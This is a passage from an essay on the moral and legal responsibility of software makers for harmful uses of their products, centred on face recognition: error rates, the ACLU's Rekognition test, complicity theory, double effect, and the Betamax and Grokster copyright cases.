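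Suppose the missing-children unit has a gallery of a million faces. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, each search returns 10 wrong faces on average, and at 1 in a million, it returns 1. Even at the lower rate, if the errors are independent of one another, about 63% of searches for a child who isn't in the gallery will return at least one wrong face.

The phone makes only one comparison each time someone tries to unlock it, so a stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting in, which is good enough for most owners. The same engine with the same threshold therefore works well enough as a lock but poorly for identifying a suspect. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones. The missing-children unit might accept ten wrong faces per search, because staff can check them in a few minutes and would hate to overlook the right child. A police force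 that sends a patrol car to every match should not accept ten. Since no setting suits all of these uses, any default favours some of them.

Suppose that, at the same threshold, the false match rate is 1 in a million for light-skinned people and 1 in 100,000 for dark-skinned people. A search of the million faces would then return, on average, 1 wrong match for a light-skinned person and 10 for a dark-skinned person. A thousand searches for each group would return about 1,000 wrong matches for light-skinned people and 10,000 for dark-skinned people.

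Several choices produced the tenfold gap or left it in place, though quite possibly nobody chose the gap itself. The maker selected the training photographs, decided whether to measure errors by group, and set the default threshold. The police decided whom to search for and how large a gallery to use. They could bring the 10 false matches back down to 1 by searching only 100,000 faces, but they would need to know about the gap, and few police forces could measure it themselves. A maker who measured the gap and kept quiet about it has accepted the result on everyone's behalf. A maker who never measured it can't claim to have left the decision to the customer, who didn't know there was one to make. If the maker published the figures and explained how to correct for the gap, much of the responsibility for the extra false matches moves to the police.

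The police could correct for the gap by raising the threshold until the rate for dark-skinned people fell to 1 in a million, but they would then miss more true matches in both groups. Separate thresholds would avoid some of that loss, but the software would have to work out which group each person belonged to. To make the software fairer, the maker would therefore be building part of the ethnic alert.

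### The Rekognition test

The 2018 dispute over Amazon's Rekognition was about a default threshold. Suppe (2018), in *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test*, reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the default threshold of 80% with 25,000 mugshots and got false matches for 28 members of Congress. Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots* reports that the test covered 535 members, cost $12.33 and had a "false match rate" of just over 5%.

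That 5% is the share of searches that returned a false match, not the rate in the formula. The test made 535 × 25,000, or about 13.4 million, comparisons, so 28 false matches is a rate of roughly 1 in 480,000, or a little higher if some members matched more than one mugshot. At that rate, searching a gallery of a million faces would return about two wrong people on average. Rekognition gave each of the 28 matches a score of at least 80%, and all 28 were wrong, so the "80%" was not the probability that a match was right.

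Connecticut Public (2018) reported that people of colour made up 39% of the members of Congress who were falsely matched but only 20% of Congress. About one in ten members of colour were falsely matched, compared with one in twenty-five of the others. The difference is worrying, but only 11 members of colour were falsely matched. The mugshots could also account for part of the difference, and the test can't separate their effect from a fault in the software. If Black people were over-represented in the mugshots, as they are in American arrests, the software compared each Black member with more faces that looked somewhat similar.

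Amazon replied that a threshold of 80% was acceptable for photos of "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, for which it recommended 95%, according to Courthouse News. Its objection was fair, because a test at 80% doesn't show what a careful police force would have got at 95%. But Amazon was supplying police forces with software whose default, by Amazon's own account, suited a different job, and it relied on them to read its advice.

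The default therefore suggests, if anything, that Amazon had ordinary photo tagging in mind, and it is poor evidence that the company was designing for the police. It is better evidence that Amazon was careless about police customers it knew it had. The company could have set a higher default for police accounts, or made every customer choose a threshold before the first search.

In June 2020, Amazon imposed a one-year ban on police use of Rekognition's face matching, and in 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely. The ACLU's numbers are for the 2018 software and don't measure the accuracy of current systems.

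### Interface, secrecy and price

Vermaas and Houkes call a visible hint about what to do with an object a "use cue". For example, a button is for pushing and a handle is for holding. Software is full of such cues, and two programs with the same face-matching engine may give different ones. A screen that shows one face, a high percentage and a button marked "send patrol" suggests that the search is over, while a screen that shows ten candidates side by side and prompts the officer for a reason for picking one suggests that it has just begun.

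They also distinguish users who misunderstand the designers' plan from users who deliberately ignore it. Clearer instructions help the first group, but the second needs a physical obstacle. On British doors, the words "push" and "pull" are instructions, and the mechanical arm that closes the door is an obstacle. Amazon's recommended threshold was an instruction, but the company could have created an obstacle by setting a minimum that police accounts could not go below.

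Secrecy features can be more revealing, since they take extra work and often suit one kind of customer much better than others. For example, someone secretly tracking a partner's phone needs the tracking program to hide its icon, disguise its name and suppress notifications, while parents who have agreed with their child to use it need none of these features. Secrecy also has lawful uses, such as a police investigation with a warrant, but they hardly explain why a maker would offer these features to the general public.

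Price also influences how software is used. The ACLU paid $12.33 for 535 searches, or just over two cents to compare one person with 25,000 others. At that price, nobody has to decide whether a search is worth the money. A customer who pays for each search still has some reason to search only when it matters, whereas a flat annual fee for every camera in a city makes it sensible to search every face that passes. A low price alone is little evidence of a maker's aims, because most companies want to keep their prices low.

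### Customers, marketing and support

A maker also narrows the uses of its product by deciding whom to approach and what to promise them. IPVM reports that NVIDIA heavily promoted its Tesla chips for China's "smart cities" and claimed in a 2017 blog post, since deleted, that they made Huawei's video management product 22 times faster. After advertising its part in a city video system, NVIDIA couldn't plausibly say it didn't know its chips were for such systems, though a company that sold chips to all comers could. But the post isn't evidence that NVIDIA knew of an ethnic alert or wanted one. Marketing shows a target use only in as much detail as the marketing gives, which is why the exact wording of Cisco's sales material in China became so important to the people who sued the company.

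Support comes last and is easy to overlook. Engineers who visit a police station to adjust the alert until it works on local faces, or who teach officers how to respond to it, are communicating a use plan in person. They also learn what the customer is doing, so the maker can no longer say that it merely supplied a general product and didn't know how it was used.

### The designer fallacy

All this assumes that a maker's choices have considerable influence over what happens later. The American philosopher Don Ihde thought people routinely exaggerate that influence. Most literary critics now reject the belief that a text means whatever its author intended, which they call the "intentional fallacy". In *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, Ihde (2008) finds the same mistake in accounts of technology in which a designer has an idea, shapes pliable material to fit it, and users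 then do as the designer wished.

Keirl (2019), in *Ihde's Praxis Philosophies and Design and Technology Education*, explains that in Ihde's account designers don't simply control their materials, because they have to experiment and respond to what they find. They have even less control over users. When Thomas Edison listed possible uses for the phonograph in 1878, he put dictation first, but the public turned it into a machine for music. Ihde calls technologies "multistable", meaning that the same object can settle into different uses in different settings, much as a drawing of a wire cube can appear to face either way.

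This objection is serious when applied to software. A general face-matching engine is more open to new uses than a phonograph because other developers can build on it. If its makers couldn't have predicted the ethnic alert, it seems unfair to say they selected it. And if critics infer from the harm that the software must have had that purpose from the start, they are committing the designer fallacy.

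This part of the objection is correct. Customers' use of a product for spying does not show that its maker designed it for spying, and a feature that later turned out to be useful to spies was not necessarily meant for them. Much of the popular case against technology companies relies on this kind of inference, and critics should drop that part.

But the charge against makers requires only that they made a harmful use easier than others, or offered it to people who wanted it, not that they controlled what users did. Ihde could accept that, since he held that technologies are "non-neutral". Multistability also has limits. *Adapting Ourselves, Instead of the Environment*, an article on human enhancement, quotes a summary of the idea according to which a technology can be used for a variety of purposes "but not for infinitely many". Makers have a lot of influence over which purposes those are.

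The objection also doesn't apply where customers used the product as its maker planned. Police can tell from the name what a function called "Uyghur alert" is for. And if a designer's intentions don't settle what a product is for, neither does a company's claim that its intentions were good. Pointing out the fallacy therefore weakens a common excuse as much as a common accusation.

Software makers also differ from Edison in that they often see how people use their products and can respond within weeks. Vermaas and Houkes count someone as a designer if they work out a new plan for using an existing product and pass it on to others, even if the product stays the same. Suppose a company builds its engine to sort holiday photographs, then discovers that police forces are using it to find suspects. The police came up with that use, but the company becomes a designer of it if it then writes a police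 manual, hires a police sales team and adds a button for sending patrols. The same rule applies to customers, so an officer who invents a new way to use the missing-children search and trains colleagues in it is also a designer, and shares whatever responsibility goes with that.

One possible answer to Ihde is that designers should try harder to imagine what users will do. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* recommends this, quoting a call for "creative thinking to imagine the near-unimaginable". This is sensible advice but a poor standard for blame, since nobody can be at fault for missing what was nearly unimaginable. Makers also shouldn't try to remove every freedom that users have. *Safe-by-Design* argues that a product that users cannot adapt is harder to change when an unexpected danger appears, and that designers who leave no room for adaptation exclude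 other people from decisions that concern them.

### Ranking the evidence

Evidence that a maker had a harmful use in mind is strong if it would be common when makers have that use in mind and rare when they don't. Customers sometimes misuse almost every product, so misuse alone is weak evidence. A function for detecting one ethnic group is strong evidence, because it would almost never appear in a product whose makers had no such use in mind. By this test, the kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

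| Evidence | Why it points to a target use | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A function with no other reasonable purpose | Somebody had to specify, build and test it | Another company in the supply chain added it |
| 2. Manuals, training or custom work for the harmful use | The maker is teaching customers the use plan | A reseller acted without the maker's knowledge |
| 3. Advertising that promises the harmful use | The maker is looking for customers who want it | Sales staff promised more than the product does |
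| 4. Secrecy features, or training data sorted by a sensitive trait | They take effort and suit some uses much better than others | Lawful investigations; tests for unequal errors |
| 5. The choice of customers and the form of the price | The maker knows what such customers tend to do | The same customers also have acceptable uses |
| 6. Default settings | Many customers never change them | The maker set them for another use, or without much thought |
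| 7. What customers actually did | A use that many customers share may be one the maker encouraged | The customers thought of it themselves |
| 8. Unequal error rates, or statistics about a whole field | They show who is likely to suffer harm | Poor testing; other people's decisions |

The order of the table is a judgement, and particular facts can change it. A brochure that names the victims is stronger evidence than an ambiguous function, and misuse counts for more if the maker knows about it and then supports it. The table leaves out a maker's statement that its product is general-purpose, because a company would say so whether or not it was true.

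The 2018 test report belongs in the first row, and it lists the Uyghur alert as a function of Megvii's software, not of Huawei's equipment. NVIDIA's blog post belongs in the third row as evidence about city surveillance, not ethnic sorting. The ACLU's test of Rekognition is evidence only for the sixth and eighth rows. It gave Amazon good reason to change a setting but did not show that Amazon had built Rekognition to misidentify anyone.

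## Moral responsibility when someone else does the harm

Suppose a police force switches on a software alert that flags people by ethnicity, and officers detain the people flagged. The maker may have built the product for this purpose, but it can still reply that it detained nobody. The officers knew what they were doing, and no one forced them. This reply clears the maker only if a user's free choice relieves the supplier of responsibility.

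### The intervening act

*Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is an influential account of how later choices affect responsibility. Every event depends on many conditions. A house fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped cigarette, but people call only the cigarette the cause. According to Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Hart and Honoré found two principles behind such judgements. People pick out either something abnormal, such as a short circuit, or somebody's free choice. So if one person creates a situation and another exploits it by a free, deliberate and informed act, that act, which lawyers call an intervening act, breaks the causal link between the earlier conduct and the harm.

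In the English case *R v Kennedy*, a man prepared a dose of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held in 2007 that the user's own choice broke the causal link between the supplier and the death, according to PastPaperHero, a study site for law students. A software maker seems to have at least as strong a defence as the supplier, since the officers who use an ethnic alert are also informed adults acting freely.

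Critics complain that Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of how people talk. One critic, Jane Stapleton, calls judges' appeals to common sense about causes "an empty slogan". Summers answers that psychologists have since tested the two principles by giving people short stories, changing the details and asking who or what caused the outcome. The results support both principles, though Summers thinks both need refining. This helps the defence, because it suggests that companies didn't invent the idea to suit themselves. But experiments on how people assign causes don't show how they ought to assign blame. Hart and Honoré themselves accepted that people who fully understood these notions might no longer want to judge responsibility by them.

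The principle identifies the cause of a harm but leaves open whether the earlier person did wrong. Kennedy was not guilty of manslaughter, but he was still guilty of supplying heroin. In the same way, the maker of an ethnic alert can be right that it detained nobody and still have to answer for building the alert. This is a better reply to a maker than saying it saw the harm coming, as critics often do. Foresight alone doesn't defeat the principle, because Hart and Honoré thought a free act could break the link even when it was natural and probable.

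### When the link holds

Some later choices don't break the link between the earlier wrongdoer and the harm. In *R v Pagett*, a man used a girl as a human shield, and a police officer aiming at him shot her dead. Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* uses the case to illustrate that the officer's shot was not the kind of free act that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. In *R v Wallace* (2018), the victim chose euthanasia after suffering catastrophic injuries in an attack, and that choice did not automatically relieve the attacker of responsibility.

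A choice can also be free but badly informed. Miller and Bossomaier (2024), in *Cybersecurity, Ethics, and Collective Responsibility*, imagine criminals who lock a hospital's records, causing a nurse to give a patient the wrong dose of a drug. The criminals are responsible for the patient's death, even though the nurse gave the dose. An officer who arrests someone because of a false match is in a similar position if the maker never disclosed the software's error rate. In that case, the officer's decision does little to excuse the maker.

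Miller and Bossomaier also say that much of the harm from face recognition depends on people who act later, for example by imprisoning someone the software has located. The loss of privacy is more direct. An alert system that scans every passer-by intrudes on them before any officer decides whom to stop, although somebody at the police force chose to turn it on.

The link between the maker and the harm is also harder to break when the maker prompted the user's choice. Hart and Honoré dealt separately with cases in which one person gives another a reason or an opportunity to act. Someone who bribes an official still bears some responsibility for what the official does, even though the official was free to refuse. So a company that persuades a police force to want an ethnic alert can't use the force's decision as an excuse, because its sales campaign aimed to bring about that decision.

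A supplier may have to answer for what a customer does even if it did not prompt the customer to do it. In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke proposes that people are accountable for a harm someone else causes if they could reasonably foresee it and they provided the means or the opportunity. Being accountable means having to consider the harm beforehand and justify the decision afterwards, and a good justification may remove the blame. Uniacke adds that people who supplied the means have a stronger duty to prevent the harm than bystanders do. For example, if a company learns that the police are using its missing-children search on demonstrators, it has more reason to intervene than a rival that reads about it in the newspaper.

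### Degrees of complicity

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold that contributing knowingly is enough, even if the contributor doesn't share the wrongdoer's aims or join in the act. On this view, a company that builds an ethnic alert purely for the money can't avoid responsibility by saying that it has nothing against the group. This moral threshold is lower than the legal test for aiding and abetting.

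Above the threshold, blame varies a good deal. The blog post *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula, which in words is:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

An accomplice's responsibility depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew the act was wrong. If a robber forces a bank teller to hand over money, the teller is neither responsible nor to blame. How much an accomplice contributed depends on how essential the help was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether the accomplice could have undone it. Accomplices also differ in how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. Some merely comply with someone else's plan, some eagerly adopt it, and some draw up the plan themselves.

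To illustrate with invented numbers between 0 and 1, suppose the persecution of a minority has a badness of 0.8. The company that builds the alert for money acts freely and knows what the alert is for, so its responsibility is 1. Its contribution is 0.9 and its shared purpose is 0, so its blameworthiness is 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A chip manufacturer that sells to everyone and only half suspects this use might have a responsibility of 0.3 and a contribution of 0.1, which gives 0.024. The builder of the alert is then thirty times as blameworthy as the chip manufacturer. If the builder also wanted the persecution to succeed, full shared purpose would add 1, for a total of 1.72.

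Nobody can measure these quantities. Badness also doesn't appear in the formula's second half, so eagerly sharing the purpose of a petty theft oddly adds as much blame as eagerly sharing the purpose of a massacre. The formula is still useful because it separates considerations that people tend to run together. A maker that proves it never shared the police's aims has reduced only one of these considerations to zero.

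The philosopher Christopher Kutz gives more weight to whether someone took part. In *Complicity* (2000), he discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved hundreds of aircraft, so no single crew made much difference. On his view, each crew member is still accountable for what they did together, because each intentionally joined in. An engineer on the alert project would likewise be accountable, even if colleagues could easily have finished the work alone. Kutz's view is harder to apply to the supplier of a general face-matching engine, who has not joined the police's project. Lepora and Goodin's account can hold that supplier responsible, but only if the supplier knows what the police are doing.

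Someone can be complicit and still have made the right decision. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holds that an accomplice's contributing act is always blameworthy, but Lepora and Goodin think it can be the right thing to do if there is no other way to achieve some greater good. A company might keep supplying the missing-children search to a brutal police force because otherwise nobody would look for the children. It would still contribute to whatever else the police did with the search, so it would have reason to limit what the product can do.

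### Double effect and expected value

Judging how blameworthy a maker was is different from advising a maker who has yet to decide. One guide for that decision is the doctrine of double effect, which Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence inspired. It concerns acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. As Uniacke sets it out, such an act is permissible if it meets four conditions:

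1. The act itself is good or at least morally indifferent.
2. The person doing it does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect comes from the act and not from the bad effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

In Uniacke's example, a driver whose brakes fail swerves away from a group of children towards one pedestrian. The driver doesn't intend to hit the pedestrian, and the swerve would save the children just as well if the pedestrian jumped clear. Using the pedestrian as a shield for the children would be different. The driver must also avoid hitting the pedestrian if possible, for instance by sounding the horn.

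Uniacke says that dual-use work is not a typical case of double effect, because the harm is uncertain and depends on what someone else does. She sees no reason in principle why the doctrine couldn't apply when another person causes the harm, but she warns that this alone doesn't show it applies to dual-use dilemmas. She does think the doctrine draws attention to questions that dual-use work also raises, such as how far people must go to prevent harm they have made possible. For software, the duty to take reasonable steps against harm may matter most. If a maker could block the harmful use and keep the useful one with reasonable effort and expense, its good intentions don't excuse leaving the harmful use open.

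Thomas Douglas, in another chapter of the same book, starts from the consequences of a decision. Its expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Douglas imagines a scientist whose influenza research has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected value is 0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −2,500 lives. Not doing the research has an expected value of zero, so the scientist should not do it, even though a vaccine is ten times as likely as an attack.

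The two approaches can disagree. Suppose a company has no money to keep its missing-children search running. A police force offers to buy an ethnic alert and to pay a fee for each person it detains because of the alert. The company expects 200 innocent people to spend a night in a cell. The fees would pay for the search, which would then have a 50% chance of finding ten more children. If the company counts each detention as −1 and each child found as +100, the expected value of selling the alert is:

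0.5 × 10 × 100 − 200 × 1 = +300

Refusing has an expected value of zero and selling has a positive one, so by expected value the company should sell. Under the doctrine of double effect, it may not sell, however high the expected value, because the money for the search would come from the detentions. If the police detained nobody, the plan would fail. The company would be using the detained people to pay for the search, much as the driver would be using the pedestrian as a shield.

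The example shows a weakness in each approach. The expected value depends on the weight the company chose for a night in a cell. If that weight were −3 instead of −1, the expected value would be 500 − 600 = −100, and the company should refuse. A simple total also ignores the fact that the people in the cells aren't the ones who benefit. Douglas discusses such objections and proposes expected value as a starting point, from which people may depart if they can justify doing so.

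The verdict under double effect can depend on details that seem not to matter. If the police paid a flat fee instead, the company would no longer need anyone to be detained. The detentions would become a side effect, though the same 200 people would suffer them. The verdict would depend on whether building an ethnic alert is itself a morally indifferent act. A critic would describe the act as giving the police a way to pick out a minority, while the company would describe it as writing software for a lawful customer. The critic's description is better because it includes what the company knows its product is for. But the doctrine has no rule for choosing between descriptions, so for a mercenary maker it is more useful to ask whether it knowingly contributed to the harm than whether it intended the harm.

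### Kalashnikov's rifle

Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 assault rifle, blamed politicians for how people used it. He had started work during the Second World War to arm Soviet soldiers against Germany. The philosopher John Forge rejects this excuse in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), an exchange with Jai Galliott.

Forge accepts that Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the German army. But a design differs from a weapon because people can reproduce it elsewhere and for other wars. Tanks of the same design helped suppress uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and manufacturers in at least ten countries have made tens of millions of Kalashnikov rifles. Forge reasons that providing a means to harm is wrong unless there is good reason to think it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. He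 argues that no weapon designer can have such a reason, since no designer can know all the future uses. He concludes that a moral person should not do weapons research at all.

Forge holds that designers are responsible for creating the means to kill, but are responsible for particular killings only if they had reason to expect the weapon's use in that conflict. Paul Mauser designed a rifle in 1898 that German death squads used in 1941, and Forge thinks it would be absurd to hold him responsible for their massacres. Later in the exchange, Forge says that Kalashnikov shares responsibility even though Kalashnikov could not have foreseen the events of 1953. This is hard to reconcile with Forge's rule unless he means only responsibility for creating the rifle.

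Galliott agrees that designers are responsible for uses they intended or could reasonably have foreseen, but objects that Forge's argument would also count against designing cars. Cars kill people too, and governments regulate them rather than forbid anyone to design them. Forge answers by separating three kinds of purpose. The primary purpose of an assault rifle is to kill or injure, because its designer made it for that. Stopping an incident by threatening to shoot is a derivative purpose, since the threat works only because the rifle can kill. Putting a flower in the barrel is a secondary purpose, which the rifle serves only by accident. Forge holds that designers are always responsible for the primary purpose, and a truck's primary purpose is not to run people over.

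This is a good answer about trucks, but it limits how much of Forge's argument carries over to software. The primary purpose of a general face-matching engine is to compare faces, so its designers, like truck designers, are not in Kalashnikov's position. An ethnic alert is designed primarily to pick out members of a group for the police. Although that isn't killing, its designers can't call the resulting stops an accident. They are also responsible for a derivative effect if people stay at home because they fear the cameras will recognise them. Forge's point about designs applies even more strongly to software that a maker hands over, because copying a program is far easier than setting up a rifle factory.

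Galliott also objects that Forge leaves no room for degrees of responsibility. Forge replies that blame comes in degrees even if responsibility doesn't. This brings their views closer, since Forge can then say that Kalashnikov is responsible for providing the rifle but much less to blame for a massacre than the people who ordered it.

Their deeper disagreement is about whether anyone has a duty to prevent harm. Galliott thinks that companies with the skill to build safer weapons ought to build them, for example by programming a missile to abort its strike if it detects a Red Cross symbol. Forge holds that no one is to blame for failing to prevent harm, including a designer who refuses to build safer weapons. This seems too strict, because someone who could easily have prevented a strike on a hospital and chose not to has surely done something wrong.

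### "Someone else would build it"

Galliott warns that if reputable companies withdraw, "a less reputable manufacturer" may take over. Software makers often use a simpler version of this argument, claiming that if they refuse, someone else will build the same product, so refusing would prevent nothing and building it does no harm.

Under the expected-value approach, this can be a real consideration. Douglas notes that someone else might produce the same result anyway, so a decision-maker should compare two gambles instead of comparing a gamble with nothing happening. In the example of the police fees, suppose each detention counts as −3 and there is an 80% chance that a rival will sell the alert if the company refuses. The sale then adds only 20% of the expected harm:

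500 − 0.2 × 600 = +380

Without the rival, the result was −100, so a guess about what another company would do has turned a clear reason to refuse into a strong reason to sell. The maker profits by guessing high, and Douglas lists self-serving bias among the problems with this way of deciding. A rival might also need another two years, charge more, or fail, and in each case refusing would spare some people.

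One engineer whom Widder and Nafus interviewed had acted on this kind of reasoning. His team supplied tools for detecting whether an image contains a face, and removed parts that would have made it too easy to adapt them to recognise whose face it is. He admitted that anyone with enough skill could still train a recognition system, but it would take more work. Makers who claim that refusal is pointless tend to consider only whether someone could build the product, and not how many people would bother.

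But suppose three companies can each build the alert, and each is sure that another will if it refuses. Each can then say that its own decision makes no difference, so all three would be excused for an alert that would not exist if they all refused. A hired killer could likewise say that the client would have hired someone else. In *Complicity and causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner argues that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without making a difference to it. The company that sells the alert does make a difference, because the police use its product to detain people, even though they might have detained people without it. Kutz's view rules out the excuse more directly, because on that view joining in is enough to be complicit.

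Galliott's version is the most respectable because it includes a promise to do the job better. A maker who relies on it should be able to name the safeguards that a less scrupulous rival would leave out. That promise can justify building a missing-children search with strict limits on whose photographs the police may load, but greater accuracy can't justify an ethnic alert, which does harm when it works as intended. Forge answers Galliott that the weapons wouldn't exist if everyone agreed to a ban. An industry or a government should aim for such an agreement, but the answer is less help to a single company whose rivals haven't agreed to one.

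### Many hands

A software product usually passes through many people and companies. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the result as the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to find anyone who did enough, or knew enough, to take the blame. Hopkins and colleagues describe a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, where each participant can plausibly blame another and few keep the records that would show who was responsible.

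The excuse that customers made an informed choice is weaker if they did not know of the risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why they may not: the supplier may keep the risk confidential, the supplier may not know of it either, or the risk may arise only when several companies' components work together.

Widder and Nafus studied how the people who write the software see this. They interviewed 27 people in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, mostly for about an hour each. The interviewees included employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. They were recruited through public emails, personal contacts, paid services and referrals, and all but one identified as men. The study is therefore good evidence of how some engineers think, but it can't reliably show how common their views are.

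The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they usually thought that preventing it was someone else's job. They believed that control over harm grows as software gets closer to a particular use, so those who made general tools felt they had the least control. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had turned the pipe into gun barrels. He didn't know how he could stop that "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer who built translation software placed "the final responsibility" with the client who deployed it. But people closer to the users also left the question to others. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers.

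Widder and Nafus argue that building software in modules is sensible engineering but can also narrow what people feel responsible for. A researcher on military AI worried about statistical bias inside a weapon system, but much less about whom his customers would aim it at. Growth in the number of clients had a similar effect. One interviewee knew his current clients and was confident that none of them did harm, but expected to lose track once there were 10,000.

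Most of them seemed sincere. An engineer who makes a general library faster has little control over an ethnic alert that someone builds with it years later. But not everyone in the chain can be right that control lies further along. If every supplier waits for the next one to deal with a harm they can all see, nobody will, and each has contributed to that outcome.

The study's remedies range from modest to radical. Each company could add what it knows to a document passed along with the software. Customers could question their suppliers about how they obtained their data, as buyers of physical goods often do, and contracts could require answers. Or developers could give up on general-purpose products and build each system with the people it affects. Widder and Nafus describe a team that met weekly with community health workers for 19 months to create a patient intake form. Few companies would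 accept that pace, so the first two measures are more likely to spread, even though they leave out people who are neither suppliers nor customers.

### The company and its engineers

According to Miller and Bossomaier, moral responsibility belongs jointly to the individuals in a company and not to the company itself, although the company can have legal and institutional duties. An advantage of this view is that an inquiry can't stop at "the company decided", because somebody proposed the ethnic alert and somebody approved it. But the view may understate what an organisation can do wrong. Ten teams might each act reasonably on what they know and together release a harmful product because nobody combined their knowledge. Miller and Bossomaier could answer that combining it was some manager's job, which is often true.

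A person's responsibility for a harm doesn't shrink because more people took part. If two people push a stranger off a bridge together, neither is only half to blame. Within a software company, responsibility varies with what each person knew and had the power to do. The engineer who wrote the function that reports a person's ethnicity must have known what it did, while a colleague who made the same product load faster may not have known that the function existed. If managers kept the customer's purpose from the engineers, the managers bear the blame that the engineers' ignorance removes.

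Some ignorance is a choice, however. The technical lead who enjoyed the distance from his military customers said it let him "turn a blind eye". Another interviewee, who also lacked the full facts, wanted his employer to tell him where his software was being used and for what purpose.

Engineers who do find out what their work is for can have more influence than they expect. One woman in the study looked through a client's training videos for an "object tracking" project. They showed garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night, and she realised that the system would report them for taking breaks. Her team kept putting the project off until the client went away. The client may have hired someone else, and an open refusal would have been more honest, but even these skilled employees thought delay was their safest option. Galliott argues that companies should let engineers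 do what is right without fear of punishment, and a company that makes it risky to refuse shares the blame when engineers go along.

### How far blame can reach

The defence is right that blame has to stop somewhere. An ethnic alert depends on cameras, chips, programming languages, electricity and mathematics. If contributing to a harm were enough for blame, everyone who made any of these would be guilty, and the word would lose its meaning. Williams-Jones argues in *When Intent Isn’t Enough* that responsibility for dual-use research is shared by researchers, institutions, funders and governments, and that sharing it does not reduce it. He also warns that treating dual use as an accusation makes people keep quiet about risks, and that too much precaution holds back useful work.

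Designers also can't foresee every use, and blaming them for what nobody could have predicted would only discourage them from designing. Nor should makers have to supervise everything their customers do. Others can hold customers to account for what they freely choose to do, and a rule that moved all the blame to the maker would let a police force excuse its own abuses by blaming its software.

The difficult cases are those in which a maker can predict that some customers will misuse its product but not which ones. If 1% of a company's 10,000 customers will misuse its product, the company can be sure of about 100 abusers without being able to name one. Uniacke considers a bartender who takes due care but will almost certainly, at some point, serve someone who then drives drunk and hurts somebody. Few people think it wrong to take the job. Bartenders can be almost certain of an accident over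 a whole career without having a reason to refuse any particular customer. The supplier of a general face-matching engine is in the same position, provided that it also takes due care. But a bartender who sees a drunk customer pick up the car keys has a reason to refuse that customer another drink, and a supplier has the same kind of reason not to renew the contract of a police force that has asked for help in sorting faces by ethnicity.

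## Laws that judge the product by its uses

The same software can pass one legal test and fail another. American copyright law uses a lawful-uses test, under which selling a product that has substantial lawful uses does not by itself make the seller liable for the unlawful ones, even if the seller knows that some customers will misuse it. Other laws use a primary-design test, which depends on what a product is mainly designed for. These laws can make it a crime to sell a spying tool before anyone has spied with it.

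### The Betamax

In the 1970s Sony began selling the Betamax, a home video recorder. Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued in 1976, complaining that owners were copying their films and programmes from television. They wanted damages from Sony rather than from the owners, and an order that would either stop Sony from selling the machine or make the machine unable to record copyrighted broadcasts.

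In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court relied heavily on surveys of several hundred Betamax owners by each side. Most owners used the machine mainly for "time-shifting", which means recording a programme to watch once, later. Even in the studios' own survey, 75.4% of owners did this at least half the time. Some copyright holders did not object. The professional sports leagues, for example, testified that they didn't mind, and sports made up 7.3% of all recording. The court also held that time-shifting at home was fair use, an exception to copyright, even when the copyright holder did object. The Betamax was therefore "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and Sony was not liable for selling it to the public.

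The court borrowed this rule from patent law, where the seller of an ordinary article of commerce is not liable merely because a buyer uses it to infringe a patent. Without this rule, a patent's owner would control the sale of products that the patent doesn't cover, and the studios would have gained similar control over video recorders, which they had not invented.

The decision was close. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, recounts that the justices first voted five to four against Sony, but one of them had second thoughts and the result changed. The decision also depended on facts that many software makers can't claim. Sony had contact with its customers only at the moment of sale, and it didn't know which of them would infringe. The court noted that trademark law has a stricter rule for a supplier who keeps serving a particular customer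 it knows is infringing, and that Sony had not done this either.

### Grokster and inducement

Two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, later gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. Film studios and record companies sued. Their statistician found that nearly 90% of the files on one of the networks were copyrighted. The lower courts still cleared both companies, because people could also use the software to share Shakespeare's works or songs that bands had chosen to give away.

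The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this in 2005. It held that a company is liable for inducement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use to infringe copyright, and shows that aim by what it says or does. If the product has substantial lawful uses, a court can't infer a bad purpose from the product alone, but it can still consider other evidence of one.

Both companies had also pursued the users of Napster, a file-sharing service that was losing in court. StreamCast drafted an advertisement that asked, "When the lights went off at Napster . . . where did the users go?" The court counted it as evidence of what the company wanted, even though nobody could establish whether it ever ran. StreamCast's chief technology officer had said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued". Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files. Both earned their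 money from advertising, so they gained more as people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing.

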